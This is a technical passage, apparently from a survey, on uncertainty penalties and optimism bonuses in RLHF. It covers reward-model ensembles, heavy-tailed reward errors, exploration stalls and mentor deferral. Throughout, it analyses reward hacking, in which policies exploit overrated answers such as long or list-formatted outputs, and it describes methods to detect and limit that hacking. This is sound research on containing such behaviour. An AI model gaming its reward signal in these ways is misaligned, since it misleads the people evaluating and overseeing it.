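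PET's lead was larger on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best other method. For this task, the model that scored the results had also labelled the training data, so the labels contained no human error.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, a later version of the paper, states in its subtitle that KL regularization is not necessary. The results support this for small models on two narrow tasks. A KL penalty also preserves abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and a win rate on summaries wouldn't show whether the policy had lost them. This version also reports that PET removed most of the reward model's bias toward long answers.

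That bias may explain a puzzle in the best-of-N results:

| N | Ordinary reward model | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET's advantage shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 as N grew, and results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at N = 128. If PET helped by preventing reward hacking, its advantage should have grown with N. PET seems to have made the scores more accurate even where there was little hacking to prevent.

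### What the successes have in common

The penalty has to be large where the reward model overrates answers. Zhang and colleagues' last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between the reward and the gold reward, as did the disagreement among three reward models with 7 billion parameters. For an ensemble of three smaller models, the correlation was much weaker, and on summaries it was negative. A penalty based on that ensemble would tend to favour the most overrated summaries, and in their tests it lost to a penalty based on the last layer by 26% to 64%. The sweep by Yu and colleagues also supports this, since the same kind of penalty gained at most 3.7 points with random features, instead of 9.8.

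In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and found that reward hacking could be detected in its internal representations. Answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the starting policy's answers there, while the trained policy's normal answers did not. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets. The researchers penalize this distance during training and prove that the penalty is equivalent to pessimism about the reward.

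The same distance can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if its distance is greater than that expected for about 99% of the starting policy's answers. Roughly 1% of ordinary answers will be flagged by chance, but a rise in the flagged share during training is a sign of hacking.

Some of the low-uncertainty answers also have to be good, because a pessimistic agent will mostly choose among them. PET is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as policies whose answers the comparisons cover well, and the same is true of the ensemble method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PET's bound also contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5 this is about 22,000, which makes the bound too loose for working out how many comparisons a developer needs.

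The answers in the data can come from models other than the reference policy. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. A small model trained on it can find well-covered answers that are better than its own, but a KL penalty discourages it from moving toward them. An ensemble allows it to move toward them if the ensemble's members agree. When they disagree, the ensemble method has to reject many answers before it accepts one. If the lowest probability that any member gives each answer, added up over all answers, is only 0.01, the method may need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of producing an answer.

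Finally, the optimization must be strong enough to exploit the reward model's errors. On GSM8K, the gain from the penalty was three times as large at N = 512 as when each method used its best N. Before adding a penalty, a developer can test for this by increasing N or the number of training steps and checking whether the gold reward falls. If it doesn't fall within the range the developer plans to use, there is little reward hacking for the penalty to prevent.

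### Errors that all the reward models share

A penalty on disagreement can't detect errors that all the models share, such as the overrating of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Suppose five reward models all overrate lists by about 2 points, and their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so cancelling the error would take α = 400. The same α would subtract 200 points from an honest answer with a variance of 1.

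Pessimism can make a shared error worse. If the reward models all overrate lists, the penalty lowers the scores of other answers on which the models disagree, so lists become more attractive by comparison. If lists are also common in the policy's usual output, their feature-prediction error will be low, so it won't reveal the problem either. PET could lower the scores of lists, but only if the human comparisons don't support them.

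### Heavy-tailed overestimates

Some overestimates are rare but enormous, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not protect against them. They treat the score as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If it is, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing hugely overrated answers.

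Suppose the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t², and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. The average error above t is 2t, so the policy's score rises by about 20 points whatever t is. The divergences, however, depend on t differently:

| Errors made more common | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 100 |
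| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 100 |

In the second row, 99.9% of the policy's answers are unchanged, so the true reward hardly changes. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain in score would need a KL divergence of 200. The χ² divergence stays at 100 in every row, so a χ² penalty prevents this particular exploit. But if the probability of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the χ² divergence would also shrink toward zero.

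Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper bound. They prove that the true reward then grows without limit as the KL coefficient falls toward zero. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. For example, when a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects quality.

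They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text and the larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were close to normally distributed, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores found a response that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot would almost never have produced it. Giving that response 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and result in a KL divergence of 13 from the original chatbot. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and other reward models could behave differently.

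Training also can't make an overrated answer more common until the policy has produced it. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to find an answer that occurs once in 100 million samples unless milder versions lead toward it. Kwa and colleagues therefore don't expect every KL-penalized policy to fail in this way.

If only one model in the ensemble makes such an error, an uncertainty penalty can stop the agent from exploiting it, depending on the form of the penalty. Suppose one of five models scores an answer t and the other four score it 0. The mean is then 0.2t and the variance 0.16t². With α = 0.25, the variance rule gives 0.2t − 0.02t², which never exceeds 0.5 and is negative once t exceeds 10. The entropic score never exceeds 0.9. But a standard deviation penalty with k = 0.25 leaves 0.1t, which grows without limit. Removing the incentive would require k above 0.5.

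Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Capping only the high scores is enough and, unlike a sigmoid, still shows how bad the worst answers are. A developer could set the cap slightly above the best score that human judges have confirmed, and apply it to each reward model's score before averaging, so that no single model can raise the average by much.

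## When pessimism stalls learning

A penalty on uncertainty can keep an agent away from the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a known option pays 0.5 per use. For a new option, the agent has a normal posterior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5, and the option in fact pays 0.8. The entropic score of the new option is

0.6 − (α/2) × 0.25 = 0.6 − 0.125α

which is below 0.5 for any α above 0.8. An agent with α = 1 scores the new option at 0.475 and picks the known one. It learns nothing from this about the new option, so it makes the same choice next time and loses 0.3 points per use for as long as it runs.

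If the agent tried the option once, it would usually stop avoiding it. When observed payoffs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical first observation of 0.8 raises the mean to 0.7 and halves the variance, which raises the score to 0.64. An agent that overrates an option tries it and corrects the estimate, so the mistakes that last are mostly underestimates.

Risk-neutral agents can get stuck too. If the new option had a posterior mean of 0.4, an agent with α = 0 would never try it either. Pessimism makes an agent avoid more options. At this level of uncertainty, an agent with α = 1 avoids every option with a mean below 0.625.

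The trap also depends on the agent ignoring what it would learn from a trial. Suppose one trial reveals the new option's payoff exactly, and the agent then keeps whichever option is better. For an agent with α = 1 that applies the entropic formula to its total reward, the trial is worthwhile even with only two choices to make. Above α ≈ 1.9, the agent refuses the trial no matter how many choices remain. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited future gains add only a limited amount of utility, which is too little to offset the risk of one bad trial.

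Most trained policies choose partly at random, though they don't plan for learning. Suppose the reference policy picks the new option 10% of the time and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. Training raises this share to 23% with α = 0. It lowers the share to 8% with α = 1, which slows learning, and to about one choice in 1,700 with α = 5, which nearly stops it.

### The same formula with the sign reversed

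O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, gives an agent the certainty equivalent

τ ln E[exp(r/τ)]

which equals μ + σ²/(2τ) for a normal posterior. This is the entropic formula with α = −1/τ, so the penalty becomes a bonus for exploring. With τ = 1, the new option scores 0.725 and the agent tries it. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns, because it is proportional to the variance.

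The agent's optimistic score is an upper bound on what it can expect from the best policy. O'Donoghue chooses the τ that makes this bound as tight as possible, so τ doesn't have to be picked by hand. For the two options above, that gives τ ≈ 0.4, and the agent picks the new option 74% of the time. Once the new option's posterior has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks it 93% of the time. Under some assumptions, O'Donoghue proves a limit on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The method also did better than other exploration methods on DeepSea, a standard test in which the reward is hard to find.

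Ordinary risk aversion can reduce exploration in another way. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) studied agents that explore by drawing their policy parameters from a normal distribution. On a one-dimensional test problem, risk-averse updates always narrowed this distribution, while risk-seeking updates could widen it. They warn that a risk-averse agent may settle on a policy too early.

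"Always" is true of that problem but not of every problem. Where the reward has slope g and curvature h, adding a small variance v to the settings changes the entropic score by about

(h − αg²)v/2

Where the reward is linear, the curvature term h is zero, so any positive risk aversion α makes exploration lower the score. Exploration still raises the score if the reward curves upward strongly enough.

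The penalty narrows exploration here because it covers all variation in reward, including variation the agent creates on purpose. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to variation across hypotheses, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do. Their risk-averse agents still tended to explore less. In a small grid world this made almost no difference, and the risk-seeking agents had more regret because they explored too much. In an option-pricing task, the agent with a risk parameter of 0.001 was overly cautious, but those with 0.01 and 0.1 were not. This reverses the expected order, so the experiment gives little guidance on how much aversion is too much.

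### Optimism in online preference learning

Developers can learn preferences offline, from comparisons they collected before training, or online. In online learning, the current policy writes new answers, judges compare them, and the developer retrains on the enlarged dataset. The usual version may not solve the problem, because the judges see only what the policy already tends to write.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that learning can stall for a long time under online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β gets smaller, online DPO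 stays at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is 6 rounds for β = 0.05, 259 for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. The example contains no penalty on uncertainty, and adding one would make the stall worse.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) adds optimism without estimating uncertainty. It fits the reward to the comparisons as usual, but gives a bonus to rewards under which the best policy would achieve a high value. If several rewards fit the data about equally well, the agent uses the one with the highest achievable value.

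The bonus turns out to be simple. If π is the best policy for a reward r and V is the value it achieves, including the KL penalty, then

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + V

Comparisons leave the zero point of r open, so Mei and colleagues set the average reward of a fixed distribution of ordinary answers to zero. Averaging both sides over those answers gives

V = −β E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

A high V therefore means that π gives ordinary answers less probability than the reference policy does. The bonus lowers the probability of these answers, and the comparisons raise it again for the ones judges like.

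The bonus needs a fixed zero point, because otherwise adding a constant to every reward raises V without changing the policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the plain bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. If the developer replaces the KL penalty with certain other divergences, the plain bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that explicitly favours answers the reference policy rarely gives, and their best variant beat several earlier methods.

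Xie and colleagues use a bonus much like that of Mei and colleagues, and adding it to DPO takes one extra line of code. After three rounds of training, they tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions. The table shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of answers, corrected for length.

| Experiment | Without optimism | With optimism |
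|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 22.19% | 22.15% |
| Xie and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 36.10% | 38.23% with the method of Xie and colleagues, 40.12% with their own |

The last row comes from *Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). On held-out prompts from the training distribution, with the same judge as in training, the paper's three win rates were much closer together, at 72.37%, 73.01% and 73.33%. Xie and colleagues caution that changing only the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, so none of these gains is clearly larger than the noise. Three rounds may also be too few, since Mei and colleagues found in a simulation with ten options, averaged over 50 runs, that optimism led to slightly more regret in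 the first 100 rounds and less afterward.

### Comparing with the right answer

The early guarantees for optimistic methods contain very large factors. The regret bound of Mei and colleagues includes exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward model's weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. Xie and colleagues removed the dependence on 1/β, but the number of comparisons their guarantee requires still grows with exp(4R), where R is the range of the rewards.

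Chen and colleagues attribute this factor to the choice of which answer to compare against. Suppose one answer is 5 points better than a typical reference answer and another is 6 points better. Judges prefer the first to the reference answer 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time. To tell the two apart at two standard errors, a developer would need to compare each with the reference answer about 2,000 times. Judges shown the two together prefer the better one 73% of the time, so comparing them directly takes only about 14 comparisons.

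Their method therefore replaces the opponent in stages with the best policy found so far, and bases the bonus on the probability of winning instead of the reward. The number of comparisons needed then grows with R⁷. For R = 5, that factor is about 78,000, while exp(4R) is about 485 million. Both figures come from worst-case bounds and leave out other factors, so neither estimates how many labels a real project needs. Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent directly, using ordinary DPO. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when one answer always came from the starting model.

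*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can sample inefficiently. Its own method targets uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, though so far its guarantee covers only problems without varying prompts. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and compares the current policy's answers with those of the previous policy.

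### Why offline data call for the opposite sign

Xie and colleagues explain that optimism works online because the agent earns a high reward if its optimistic estimate is right and gets data that correct the estimate if it is wrong. Offline, the agent gets no new data to correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the new option actually gives a reward of 0.1 points. An online agent loses 0.4 points per trial for a few trials. A policy that a developer trains optimistically on old data and then freezes loses 0.4 points on every use, or 4,000 points over 10,000 uses.

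Mei and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of their bonus for offline data, so that the agent uses the least promising of the rewards that fit about equally well. On multiple-choice science questions, ordinary DPO got markedly worse after 1,000 training iterations, while the pessimistic version kept its accuracy.

If the agent won't collect new data, it has no reason to add a bonus for uncertainty. But a penalty still needs its own justification, such as evidence that the reward model's posterior means are too high for the answers the agent selects.

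### Exploring first and being cautious later

A developer can use optimism while collecting labels and pessimism in the deployed agent. Suppose judges give the new option 25 noisy ratings, each with a standard deviation of 1, that average 0.8. The posterior mean becomes 0.77 and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.034. The deployed agent will now choose the new option for any α up to about 16, compared with 0.8 before, so the exact value of α matters much less.

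The labels have to cover the answers the deployed agent will favor. An optimistic policy may collect labels for strange answers that no cautious agent would consider. When new kinds of request arrive after deployment, a pessimistic agent will again avoid the answers it is uncertain about and so fail to learn how good they are.

Developers can also lower α as evidence arrives. For problems where the uncertainty will resolve later, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest an agent that changes its risk parameter over time. Nass and colleagues' method requires a schedule set by hand, whereas O'Donoghue's recalculates τ from the agent's current beliefs. Mei and colleagues leave it to future work to find a rule for adapting the strength of their bonus.

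If the schedule lowers α only as labels on the new option arrive, α never falls, because the agent never tries that option. If the schedule counts all labels, the agent will eventually try the new option without having learned anything about it. Under the detection-error rule, with a 10% error rate and a standard deviation of 0.5, α drops below 0.8 after 41 labels. That drop is reasonable if the labels come from answers about as uncertain as the new option, because they then test whether the posterior can be trusted in general, but it is a mistake if they all come from familiar answers.

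### Asking before acting

Pessimism stalls learning only if the agent has to take a risk to learn. Suppose it can instead ask someone who knows the new option's reward. If the agent has only one choice to make, the answer is worth 0.15 points to a risk-neutral agent and 0.21 to an agent with α = 1. Risk aversion therefore makes this agent more willing to ask, though less willing to experiment.

Many methods have an agent ask a person for help when it is uncertain, but the person may not know the answer. Deciding whether to approve an unfamiliar plan is harder than acting safely oneself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a supervisor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complex for the supervisor ever to carry out by accident.

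Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand over control to a mentor. At each step, the agent takes the most probable worlds that together cover a set share of its posterior, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst case among them. A larger share makes it more pessimistic. The agent also draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the worst case for the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

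They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety guarantee. For a very broad class of events, the probability that the agent ever causes the event when it has never happened before is at most

(1 − s)/(cw)

Here s is the share of the posterior that the agent covers, and w is the prior probability of the true world. The factor c depends on how w compares with the prior probability of a world that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. No observation can rule out this world before the event happens. As long as it is among the worlds the agent considers, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst case of zero.

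The guarantee requires the agent to be very pessimistic. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping the probability below 1% requires the agent to cover 99.99999% of its posterior. Watching the mentor for a long time first would help, because it raises the probability the agent assigns to the true world. Nobody can compute the full method for a realistic set of worlds, and the set must include the true world. The results on performance and deferral hold only in the limit, with no bound on how often the agent needs the mentor before then.

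The proof also applies equally to disasters and breakthroughs. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause either, so the trap is permanent by design for unprecedented events. The agent can still outperform its mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

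### Exploring with a reward that can be hacked

Critics of optimism can object that it steers the agent toward responses for which the reward model is least reliable. With α = −1, the earlier response with mean 1 and variance 4 scores 3, so the agent would prefer it to a response certain to be worth 2.9. If optimization has already selected answers with inflated means, a bonus for uncertainty makes the problem worse. The bonus can also introduce its own bias. Chen and colleagues found that both optimistic methods produced answers about 4% longer than DPO's, which they attribute to the form of the bonus.

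The best reply is that labels can be collected without acting in the world. An optimistic policy can write answers that only judges see, while a more cautious one answers users. A padded or misleading answer does little harm if only a judge reads it, and if the judge marks it down, the reward model gains a training example where one is most useful.

This works only if the judge detects the trick, and a learned model with the same weakness would not. Some actions, such as a trade or a change to a live system, have effects that nobody can judge from a description. A simulator can reveal some of these effects. For the rest, the agent should keep its penalty and ask before it acts.

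### Signs of too much aversion

Excessive pessimism is easy to miss because the agent causes no visible trouble. Three measurements can reveal it:

- **The policy stays at its reference.** The KL divergence hardly grows during training. A large KL coefficient has the same effect, so the developer should repeat the run with α = 0 and the same β. If the policy then moves much further, the uncertainty penalty was holding it back.
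- **Uncertainty doesn't fall.** The developer can keep a fixed set of candidate answers, including ones the agent rejected, and recalculate their posterior variance after each round of labelling. If the variance falls only for the kinds of answer the agent already chooses, the labels aren't reaching the others.
- **Gold reward lags a risk-neutral run.** The comparison should use equal numbers of labels and stop before the risk-neutral run's gold reward peaks. After that, reward hacking pulls the risk-neutral run down and can hide the lag.

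If any of these signs appears, the developer can have judges compare rejected answers with the ones the agent chose instead. In the opening example, the rejected option is 0.3 points better, so judges would prefer it 57% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split at two standard errors would take about 170 comparisons. If the judges do prefer the rejected answers, α is too high for that kind of answer, and the new labels will have begun to reduce the uncertainty that caused the problem.
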